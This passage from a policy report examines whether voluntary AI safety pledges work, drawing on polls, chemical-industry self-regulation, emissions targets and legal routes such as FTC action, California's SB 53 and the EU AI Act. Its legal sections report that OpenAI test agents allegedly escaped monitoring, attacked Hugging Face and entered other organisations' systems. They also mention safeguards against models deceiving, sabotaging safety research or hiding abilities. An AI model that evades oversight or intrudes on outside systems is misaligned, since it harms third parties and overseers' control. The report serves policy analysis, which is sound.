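The finding about participation is the most relevant to AI. One company's safety framework does not apply to its competitors, so voters still have an obvious reason to want a law. A pledge signed by most of the leading developers removes some of that reason, even if each signatory has promised very little. On this evidence, the White House and Seoul commitments were more likely to reduce demand for legislation than any single company's framework.

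There is also evidence for the opposite effect. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* sets out two competing hypotheses about how corporate action affects support for a law. Support may fall because companies seem to be handling the problem, or rise because their action persuades people that the problem needs regulating. In two studies, announced changes to corporate practice could increase support for legislation, although the effect differed with people's political orientation. The paper notes that scholars had rarely asked whether corporate action changes what voters want, with Malhotra and his co-authors a notable exception.

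These results may be compatible, because they concern different laws. The second set of studies covered laws requiring practices the companies had already adopted, whereas Malhotra and his co-authors asked about stricter ones. A pledge could make it easier to pass a law that copies it but harder to pass one that goes further. For AI, a pledge to publish safety reports might help a bill that requires them, while weakening support for a bill that lets a regulator block a release. Neither group of researchers tested this explanation directly.

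Economic theory is similarly mixed. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* models how regulation, self-regulation and boycotts affect one another over time. In the model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. Where no regulator is active, companies regulate themselves to prevent or end a boycott, and activists benefit. How much a pledge helps campaigners therefore depends partly on whether a law was likely without it, and on whether they can credibly threaten a boycott, which would be difficult against an AI developer that sells mainly to other businesses.

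### What people want from AI regulation

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an AI pledge changes support for AI legislation. The available surveys measure what people prefer, so they give only indirect evidence of such an effect.

The largest is an experiment reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), carried out in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents chose between hypothetical proposals for regulating AI, presented in pairs. The proposals varied at random in whether they favoured innovation or safety, whether governments or technology companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. This design, called a conjoint experiment, shows how much each feature affects people's choices when they have to weigh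 it against the others.

People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it favoured safety over innovation. They also preferred government authority to self-regulation, but only by about three points. That preference came from China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents in India and South Africa had no significant preference, and those in Brazil slightly preferred self-regulation. For AI in the workplace, respondents across the seven countries had no clear preference.

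People care much more about the aim of regulation than about who carries it out, and they rated even the less popular designs above the midpoint of a seven-point scale. A pledge could therefore reassure them if they believe it will make AI safer.

American polls that ask about voluntary measures on their own find stronger opinions. *The AI Safety Majority*, by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns on AI, found that large majorities preferred compulsory measures. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, by the polling company Verasight, found considerable suspicion of the industry's own proposals. Another Verasight poll seems to point the other way, because more people held companies primarily responsible for AI safety than held the government responsible.

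| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Should review be required or voluntary? | Required 65%, voluntary 22% |
| AI Policy Institute | Who should lead on standards? | Government 62%, companies 24% |
| Verasight, on guardrails | Who should have the final say in a dispute over safety? | Government 49%, companies 16%, not sure 35% |
| Verasight, on guardrails | Whom do the companies' proposed regulations mainly benefit? | Companies 43%, both equally 15%, the public 9%, not enough information 33% |
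| Verasight, on responsibility | Who should be primarily responsible for AI safety? | Companies 43%, government 28%, an independent body 26% |

The last answer is consistent with the others, because a person can think the company that builds a model should be responsible for making it safe, as a carmaker is for its brakes, and still want the government to have the power to stop it.

Much of the gap between 65% to 22% in one poll and about three percentage points in the conjoint experiment probably comes from the method. A poll that asks only about required and voluntary review encourages people to consider only that choice. The conjoint experiment made respondents weigh government authority against other things they cared about, and averaged the results over seven countries. Elections are more like the conjoint experiment, because voters rarely choose a candidate on AI policy alone.

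A pledge that makes AI seem safer might lower demand for a law, even among people who distrust the companies. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology companies and support for regulating AI, while *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) suggests that high trust in AI itself may reduce support for government intervention. Nobody seems to have tested whether pledges have this effect, and distrust could instead protect the public from false reassurance, since a pledge can't reassure people who think the companies wrote it for their own benefit.

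Companies that signed pledges have still supported legislation. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a Politico report that OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators. However, a company may support a moderate bill partly to avoid a stricter one.

### Responsible Care and the chemical industry

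The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, created Responsible Care in October 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so the careful ones suffered for the careless ones.

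The programme resembled the AI pledges in several ways. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets for results. Each company also assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By the time of King and Lenox's study, the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

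King and Lenox tested whether members nonetheless cleaned up faster than other companies. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, to which American factories must report their emissions of certain chemicals. Their data ran from 1987 to 1996 and covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. About 130 of those companies were in the programme in 1990, and 160 by 1996.

A simple count of pounds released would have been misleading, so the researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. The weights came from the quantity at which an accidental spill requires emergency action. That quantity is one pound for a very toxic substance such as arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then compared each facility with others of its kind:

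relative emissions = actual weighted emissions − emissions predicted from the facility's size and sector

A facility with a positive figure was dirtier than expected. The researchers combined these figures into a score for each company and tracked that score from year to year.

Companies were more likely to join if they were large, had well-known names, or had higher emissions than their sector's norm. After joining, members improved their relative performance more slowly than non-members. In a stricter analysis that compared each company only with itself, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but that analysis could draw only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox therefore advise caution about claiming that the programme made its members worse. They are more confident that it didn't make members improve faster than non-members.

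The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly 50%. King and Lenox found that non-members accounted for the faster improvement after 1990, while members of Responsible Care kept improving at about their earlier rate. This may be because the programme drew critics' attention towards companies that hadn't joined. A spokesperson could still have presented the industry-wide cut as a success for the programme. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) reports Lenox's view that the general improvement came mainly from public pressure and greater efficiency.

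Members may have looked dirtier in the study because they reported their emissions more carefully than other companies did. The statistical models also explained only a small part of the variation between companies. And the codes covered more than emissions, so members might have done better on other subjects, such as worker accidents or emergency planning.

King and Lenox explain the disappointing result by arguing that a shared code can act as a "smoke screen". Without a shared code, each company responds to criticism in its own way, and outsiders can use the differences to tell the serious companies from the others. Once the companies all adopt the same general text, they look alike until outsiders can judge how each one performs. Membership also gives a company some protection if it has an accident, because it can point out that it was following accepted practice.

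That account fits the White House commitments quite well, since 16 very different companies accepted nearly the same broad wording. It fits the safety frameworks less well, because each company writes its own. Readers can compare them, and the graders have found large differences. AI companies also have more distinct reputations than chemical manufacturers had in 1990, and there are far fewer of them to watch.

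The biggest difference is in the evidence. King and Lenox could check the companies' conduct because a law made every large plant report its emissions, whether or not it had joined the programme. They warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, and for now AI is one of them. No public register records how many people red-teamed a model, how long they had or what they found, so researchers can't compare signatories with non-signatories in the same way. The chemical study gives a reason to doubt that loose AI pledges change conduct, but it can't show that they don't.

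The researchers contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that another scholar credits with reducing the risk of nuclear accidents. The institute involved fewer companies, which competed less with one another, and a government regulator backed it. The institute twice gave the regulator its own assessment of an operator, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

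### Promises with a number or a date

The AI pledges need clearer targets, but corporate emissions targets show that clarity isn't enough. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined 1,041 companies with targets that ended in 2020. It found that 88 companies missed their targets and that the targets of another 320, or 31%, disappeared.

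Finland's national airline, Finnair, was one of the 320. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that Finnair's financial statements for 2020 didn't mention the target that had come due. The company had instead set new targets for 2025 and 2045. An outsider could have noticed this just by comparing the old report with the new one.

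Even open failures drew little attention, with the media covering only three of the 88 companies that missed their targets. Jiang and colleagues found that missing a target had no significant effect on a company's stock price, media sentiment or environmental score. Yet the same study found that announcing a target had improved both media sentiment and companies' ESG scores, which rate their environmental, social and governance record. A company could therefore gain from making a promise and lose almost nothing by breaking it. NewClimate Institute, which monitors such pledges, concludes in *To make progress on climate we need to hold companies to account* that the system rewards ambition over action.

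Nearly four companies silently dropped a target for every one that openly missed one. Companies seem to prefer silence to admitting failure, even though the researchers detected no harm to those that admitted it.

AI developers are probably watched more closely, because a reporter can follow 20 signatories much more easily than 1,041 companies. The Midas Project graded the signatories soon after the Seoul deadline. But scrutiny hasn't always led to action, as the missing frameworks from Mistral and Z.ai show. The emissions study suggests that a deadline needs someone to check on the day whether it was met, and an audience that cares about the result.

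Cage-free egg pledges come closer to meeting those conditions. Food companies promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a given year, and animal welfare campaigners track whether they do. Campaigners only need to ask a company what share of its eggs now comes from cage-free hens, and anyone can understand the answer. The company can't satisfy the promise with a donation or a research project. Outsiders still depend partly on the company's purchasing figures, because they can't tell from the finished food how the hens were kept.

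Some AI promises could work this way. "Publish a model card on the day of release" specifies an act and a date, so anyone can check it. Promises about security and red-teaming are harder to check. A company can truthfully report that it red-teamed every model, and outsiders would still not know whether the testers were competent or had enough time. Whether an egg came from a caged hen is a yes-or-no question, but safety tests can range from thorough to useless. Campaigners who copied the egg pledges too closely might end up with promises that are easy to verify but don't matter much.

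### Whether scorecards change conduct

A scorecard might make up for a commitment's loose wording by supplying the standard it lacks. Companies might then act to improve their grades because they care about their reputation or because customers and officials read the results, though there is little evidence that this happens.

Responsible Care offers the most encouraging case, although King and Lenox graded the programme as a whole and not each company. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says a federal government report found that the research had a direct role in helping the programme achieve its promise. The Duke Chronicle reported that by 2002 the industry had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, later called Responsible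 Care's development "remarkable" and particularly praised its compulsory compliance and audits.

It's hard to know how much credit the study deserves, because King is describing the influence of his own work. He and Lenox also wrote in 2000 that the industry's leaders had already recognised the programme's poor performance and were moving towards outside verification, so the research may have only hastened a change that was coming anyway. Still, the case suggests that an independent evaluation can help people inside an industry who want stricter rules.

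In the emissions study, rating agencies improved companies' scores when they announced targets and didn't significantly lower the scores when the companies missed them. Ratings like these may encourage companies to make promises they don't intend to keep. The AI trackers are less likely to make the same mistake because several of them reassess the same companies and record changes. But a grade for the text of a framework, such as SaferAI's, still rewards a company for what it promises rather than what it does.

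For AI companies, the evidence that grades change behavior is mostly anecdote, such as the Future of Life Institute's own account of its influence on companies' internal discussions. Low grades evidently didn't make xAI more forthcoming, since it stopped answering the institute's survey. No tracker has shown that a company changed a safety practice because of its grade.

A better test would be to score the same companies again on the 30 indicators Wang and colleagues used, and see whether they had improved most where they first scored zero. Researchers would need to compare any gains with improvements at similar companies that nobody had graded, since publishing habits across the industry may have changed for other reasons. They would also have to check whether the companies had changed what they do or only described it better.

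Even a good assessment may achieve little by itself. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluators can find problems before a release but "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The tools she listed were measurement standards, ways to tell affected parties about failed checks, a duty to fix deficiencies, and a clear division of responsibilities. She was talking about evaluators with access to the models, and her point applies even more to a tracker based only on public documents.

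The Tuck School of Business describes similar conditions for self-regulation in general. Effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from nongovernmental organisations or the threat of regulation, and often use third parties to check compliance. A scorecard can help check compliance, but the threat usually has to come from someone else.

### What a loose pledge gives critics and staff

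Some people who would prefer a law still think the pledges are worth having. In *AI companies promised the White House to self regulate*, an article written a year after the first signing, Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, argues that without comprehensive federal legislation, the best the United States can do is demand that companies follow through on their commitments. A pledge lets a critic quote the company's own words and ask what it has done about them, instead of only saying that it ought to behave better.

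The British parliamentarians cited the Seoul commitments in their letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro, the five American senators cited OpenAI's promise of computing power, and the Brennan Center organised its questions around the White House commitments. None of them got everything they asked for, but each got information or a public statement that would have been harder to get without those commitments.

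In the first two cases, the critics relied on fairly specific wording, namely the Seoul paragraph on the role of outsiders and OpenAI's percentage. It's hard to imagine 60 parliamentarians signing a letter about a failure to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". These episodes are good evidence that a weak pledge can be more useful than none, but they don't show that the loose wording helped.

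A pledge may also help people inside the company. An employee who wants more time for testing can present it as something the company has already promised, not just a personal opinion. Jan Leike's complaint that his team at OpenAI was short of computing power might have looked like an ordinary budget dispute if the company hadn't promised the 20%. Anthropic credits its old policy with making it develop better filters for dangerous content. These arguments usually happen in private, so there is little public evidence of how often employees win them, and the companies' own accounts probably favour the successes.

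King and Lenox describe how this might work in an industry without formal penalties. Executives can shame a lagging company in a closed meeting, managers can absorb new values from the code, and companies can learn better methods from one another. King and Lenox also cite Nash and Howard's earlier study of 16 chemical facilities, which found that Responsible Care had the most influence on companies that already had some environmental programme. If AI pledges work similarly, they would be most useful to safety staff at companies that already employ many of them, and least useful at companies where nobody is in a position to quote the pledge.

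## Giving a voluntary promise legal force

A company that claims to keep a voluntary pledge when it doesn't may violate laws against deceiving customers or investors, even though breaking the pledge is not itself illegal. Legislators can go further and require a company to follow whatever safety policy it publishes, or set the duties themselves. In 2026 American authorities began to use deception law against AI developers, but courts have not yet tested their claims.

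### When a broken promise is deceptive

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under a 1983 policy statement, to prove deception the FTC must show that a company said or left out something likely to mislead people acting reasonably in the circumstances, and that the matter was material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

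This test applies whether or not the company was required to make the statement. The FTC has long brought cases against companies for breaking their own privacy policies, including policies they wrote voluntarily. Facebook settled one such case and accepted an FTC order in 2012, then agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating that order. A first violation of Section 5 usually leads only to an order, and the large fines come if the company disobeys it.

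Vague promises are hard to challenge because the FTC has to establish what a reasonable person would take the words to mean, and then show that the claim was false in that sense. If a company advertises that it tests every model for biological risks before release, one untested release makes the claim false. But almost nothing a company does would clearly contradict a claim that it is committed to empowering its trust and safety teams. Courts generally treat such statements as puffery, praise too general for anyone to rely on.

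Discretionary wording makes deception harder to prove. Under the White House commitments, a company promises to report on dangerous capabilities only as far as it considers disclosure responsible. The FTC would probably need internal documents showing that the company withheld its results for some other reason, such as embarrassment.

A promise about the future is also harder to challenge than a claim about the present. A company can make a promise honestly and later break it, so the FTC would have to show that the company never intended to keep it or had no reasonable basis for making it. Critics therefore have reason to ask companies what they have done so far, because the answer "we have kept our promise" is a statement of fact that may be false when the company makes it.

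The audience matters too. The companies made the White House and Seoul commitments to governments, and few customers have read them. The FTC presumes that explicit marketing claims are material, but it would have more trouble arguing that a consumer chose a chatbot because of a pledge about model weights. The case would be stronger if the company had repeated the pledge in advertising or in a sales document for businesses.

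### The FTC's investigation

On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating possible "unfair or deceptive acts" by AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Two weeks later the agency sent both companies civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy* reports that each ran to more than 50 pages. The agency requested marketing materials, documents on privacy policies, and records of incidents in which the companies' agents had entered other organisations' systems.

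The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may compare what the companies told customers with what happened. But the investigation also covers unfairness, which doesn't depend on any promise. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. So the FTC could win a case about the incidents without settling whether any pledge is enforceable.

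*FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reported that at the start of October the FTC had not announced whether it had found a violation. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* cites a source who says the agency also plans to question the companies' top executives. Engadget adds that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, belongs to the White House's new AI task force. That group works with the signatories of the 2026 accord, including the two companies his agency is investigating. If a signatory falsely claimed to be following the accord, the FTC could arguably treat that as deception as well.

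### The states' lawsuits

States can sue under their own consumer protection laws without waiting for the FTC. On 14 October eight of them sued OpenAI separately. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that the states accuse the company of promoting ChatGPT as safe and suitable for young people without adequately disclosing its risks. They want fines and court orders against misleading safety claims. OpenAI replied that it had introduced protections for different age groups and would keep improving them. The suits mainly concern how the chatbot treats its users, though they also cite the cybersecurity incidents.

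California's suit, filed on 16 November, is closer to the subject of the pledges. It concerns the July attack on Hugging Face and what OpenAI had told the public about its testing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI claimed to have robust monitoring and secure test environments, and that these assurances were misleading because OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later.

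Some of these assurances would be easier to disprove than others. The state alleges that OpenAI promised "constant oversight" of its experiments, which any period when nobody was watching would contradict. The assurance of "robust" monitoring is vaguer, like the wording of the pledges. OpenAI could argue that robust monitoring can still miss something, and the state would have to persuade a judge that customers understood the word to mean more.

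The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. Breaking an internal rule doesn't normally deceive the public, but the breach becomes relevant if the company had assured people that its safeguards were in place.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit singles out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He added that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. This response may help OpenAI show that its conduct was reasonable for the industry, but it doesn't rebut the charge of deception, because a statement about OpenAI's safeguards can be misleading even if its competitors' safeguards are just as weak.

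California also argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a claim that doesn't require proof of a misleading statement. The state wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up profits from them. As with the FTC's investigation, the state could win without a ruling on what OpenAI promised.

Even an unfinished case can produce information that trackers can't get. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says OpenAI otherwise answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. A tracker can only lower a company's grade for withholding records, but a court can order the company to hand them over.

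### Claims by investors

Investors can sue under American securities law if a company misled them, but they have to prove more than the FTC does. They must show that an important statement was false or misleading, that the company made it knowingly or recklessly, that they relied on it, and that it caused their losses.

Two cases from other industries show how much the wording matters. Hewlett-Packard's shareholders sued after its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 over breaches of the company's ethics code. A federal appeals court rejected their claim in 2017 because it considered the code aspirational, not a guarantee that everyone would comply. Massey Energy, a coal company, had promoted its safety record, including its published injury rate. After an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people in 2010, investors alleged that these claims had misled them. A judge let the case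 continue, and it settled for $265 million.

Most of the White House commitments are more like Hewlett-Packard's code than an injury rate. Investors would have something more definite to disprove if a developer claimed that a model had passed a particular test or scored below a published limit. They would still need to show that the false claim caused their investment to lose value.

### A promise made in exchange for something

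A government can also obtain an enforceable promise by offering something in return. When OpenAI restructured its business in 2025, it needed California's attorney general not to object. His office negotiated concessions, including a commitment to prioritise safety, according to its statement, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). OpenAI and the attorney general signed a memorandum setting out the conditions.

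One condition gave OpenAI's nonprofit foundation a year to appoint another director who didn't also sit on the board of the for-profit company. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical advocacy site, reports that Paul Christiano's appointment on 9 September 2026 met that condition about six weeks before the deadline. It complains that only two of the 11 directors are now independent in this sense, but the condition was specific enough that even a critic could confirm OpenAI had met it. A commitment to "prioritise safety" is as vague in a signed memorandum as in a pledge, so the attorney general would still have to prove what it required.

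This route works only when a government controls something that a company wants. California had that advantage because of OpenAI's unusual history as a charity. Governments could create similar opportunities elsewhere, for example by adding safety terms to their contracts to buy AI services.

### California's law on published frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) deals with broken promises more directly. Since 1 January 2026 it has required large frontier developers, in Morrison Foerster's (2025) summary, to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. These are developers that train a model with more than a specified amount of computing power and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

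The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased model weights. The company decides nearly all of the framework's content. It must review the framework at least once a year and can change it at any time, provided that it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

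The California Legislature's analysis of the bill lists three kinds of violation relevant to pledges: failing to publish a required document, making a prohibited statement, and failing to comply with one's own framework. The ban on false or misleading statements covers a company's claims about how it manages catastrophic risk and whether it follows its framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, which depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation.

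To enforce this law, the state has to establish what a company's framework requires and show that the company did something else. It doesn't need to find a misled customer or prove that a promise affected anyone's choices. This removes most of the difficulties of deception law, but the framework's wording is still a difficulty.

Legislators softened the bill before it passed. An analysis by the California State Assembly records that they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. They also let companies confidentially send assessments of the risks from internal use to a state office.

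The good-faith exemption covers only statements, so a company that honestly misread its own framework might escape liability for claiming to comply but still be liable for not complying.

SB 53 is also stricter about withheld information than the Seoul commitments, which didn't require a company to tell the public that it had withheld anything. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* allows a company to remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but the company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the full text for five years.

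### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. Within days the Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53. The accusation could have led to the law's first test.

Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them.

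OpenAI argued that a model needs the disputed safeguards only if it combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work by itself for a long time. It didn't claim to have applied the safeguards. The company acknowledged that the framework was "ambiguous" about when they were required and said it had tried to clarify this in the system card released with GPT-5.3-Codex. It concluded from its tests and the judgement of internal experts that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

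Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, objected to this answer, writing that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that even if it was, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. OpenAI's explanation appeared on the day it was needed, which makes it less persuasive than a condition written in advance. OpenAI could also have amended its framework, as SB 53 allows, but an explanation in a system card doesn't do that.

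The other objection was about the facts. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led the field on benchmarks of autonomous work. OpenAI also wrote in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) that the new model could "take on long-running tasks". That isn't necessarily long-range autonomy, because a user can steer the model as it works, but a prosecutor would certainly cite the statement as evidence.

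To win, the attorney general would have to prove that the framework required the safeguards for this model and that OpenAI didn't apply them. If a judge accepted OpenAI's reading, the state would also have to prove that the model had long-range autonomy, which even its developer can't measure reliably. Even though the rule now had the force of law, OpenAI could dispute the breach, largely because its own rule was unclear.

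The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing state law but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. It does not appear to have announced any action over GPT-5.3-Codex since. Its public investigation of OpenAI began in September, after the Hugging Face attack. The title page of the November complaint cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, but not SB 53. The unfair competition law also covers unlawful business practices, so the state could still use it to argue that OpenAI broke SB 53.

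Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". Under the law, a company can choose its own plan and change it at any time, as long as it follows the current version and is honest about it.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which follows much of SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026). The state's attorney general can then seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers and make further rules. That office could make a vague duty more precise without new legislation.

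The bill that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 would have gone further by barring developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their own frameworks allowed it. The final act dropped that ban. "Unreasonable" is also vague, but courts rather than developers would have decided what it meant.

OpenAI has called for a federal framework similar to Illinois' SB 315 that would override state laws on the same frontier risks, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. Under the proposal, a federal body would have to evaluate the most capable models, but it could only recommend safeguards, not block a release. If Congress adopted such a law, the duties in California and New York might remain in force only where the federal law repeated them.

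The European Union's AI Act relies less on voluntary promises. Since 2 August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to red-team and otherwise test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

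These duties are broad, so the Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 that sets out ways to meet them. Companies can choose whether to sign it, but the duties apply either way. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the act. Signing the code therefore has a legal benefit that signing the White House and Seoul commitments did not.

The code covers much of the same ground as the Seoul commitments but leaves developers less discretion. Signatories have to write a safety framework, send it to the Commission's AI Office, and normally provide a report on each covered model by the time they put it on the European market. They also have to use independent outside evaluators, with limited exceptions, whereas at Seoul developers agreed to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Much of this material goes to the regulator rather than the public,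 so a journalist may still find it hard to check.

| Route | What someone has to prove | Who can act | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, Section 5 | A claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers on something material | FTC | Usually an order, then fines for disobeying it |
| Securities law | The company knowingly or recklessly misled investors, who relied on the claim and lost money | Investors | Damages |
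| SB 53, since January 2026 | The company didn't follow its framework, or made false claims about it | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | New York's attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | The company didn't meet a duty in the act | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

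### Whether liability makes companies promise less

A company that is liable for breaking its written commitments has a reason to commit to less. Under SB 53, a company that promises to run ten specific tests can break the law by running nine. If it promises only "appropriate" testing, it might comply by running three, so its lawyers will probably prefer the vaguer wording.

The fine alone gives a company little reason to avoid precise promises. If a company thinks there is a 10% chance that it will break a precise promise once, its expected fine at the maximum penalty is 0.1 × $1 million, or $100,000. That is 0.02% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a framework, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. But an investigation could cost far more, and its findings could help customers, investors or other states to sue.

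Some companies now keep separate documents for legal and voluntary purposes, which is the best evidence that companies respond to this incentive. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary one. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, three months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, and continued to use its Preparedness Framework. A company with two documents can put its more ambitious promises in the one that the attorney general is less likely to enforce.

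The separation may also have innocent causes. A regulator needs a stable document that covers the subjects in the law, whereas researchers may want to revise their own policy often. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports OpenAI as saying that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, and that the other document explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". The existence of two documents also can't show what a company would have promised if it hadn't been liable.

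OpenAI's legal document is broader in some respects than its voluntary one, the Preparedness Framework. In the legal document, OpenAI undertakes to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project notes that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the risks it tracked under that framework in 2025. The EU's code requires signatories to assess the same four categories, which probably explains why they are in the legal document. A company can't avoid liability by leaving out subjects that a regulator prescribes.

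A developer can still fail to do what it wrote. In September 2026 the Midas Project again accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, because the company had published no risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed these models under its Preparedness Framework and again said it was confident in its compliance.

This allegation looks stronger than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI may have assigned the missing tiers privately, but SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish a summary of the assessments it makes under its framework when it releases a new frontier model. If OpenAI made the assessments, it should have summarised them, and if it didn't, it seems to have broken its framework. The company could argue that its published tests of cyber and weapons risks amount to these assessments under another name, though that would be harder to argue for loss of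 control.

In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. Critics might also blame liability for this, and the timing fits, but Anthropic had already put its legal commitments in another document and gave different reasons for the change. Its Responsible Scaling Policy still isn't entirely outside the law, because California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could apply to claims a company makes in a voluntary policy, subject to the good-faith exemption.

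The most direct remedy for frameworks that commit companies to too little is to require minimum content. SB 53 already does this in part by listing subjects that a framework must cover. But the framework only has to describe the company's approach to each subject, so a company can comply by accurately describing a weak approach. A stronger rule would specify what a threshold must contain, such as the capability that triggers it, the test that detects that capability and the safeguard that follows. The rule could still let the company choose the level, for the same reasons that justify leaving thresholds open.

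Legislators can also impose some duties directly, so that a company can't avoid them by leaving them out of its framework. SB 53 does this for incident reporting. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These deadlines apply however vague a company's framework is.

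OpenAI itself now wants more duties of this kind. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal to amend SB 53 so that developers must monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model getting past another organisation's security controls. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development. These amendments would require every large developer to do some of the things that California accuses OpenAI of claiming to do but not doing. Legislators would still have to decide how much monitoring is enough, or the companies would again decide for themselves.

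## Writing promises that can be checked

California can punish a company for breaking its own safety framework, but OpenAI could still dispute what its framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex. A promise has to be clear enough to test, whether it is voluntary or legally binding. Wang and colleagues made three recommendations to policymakers based on their study of the White House commitments.

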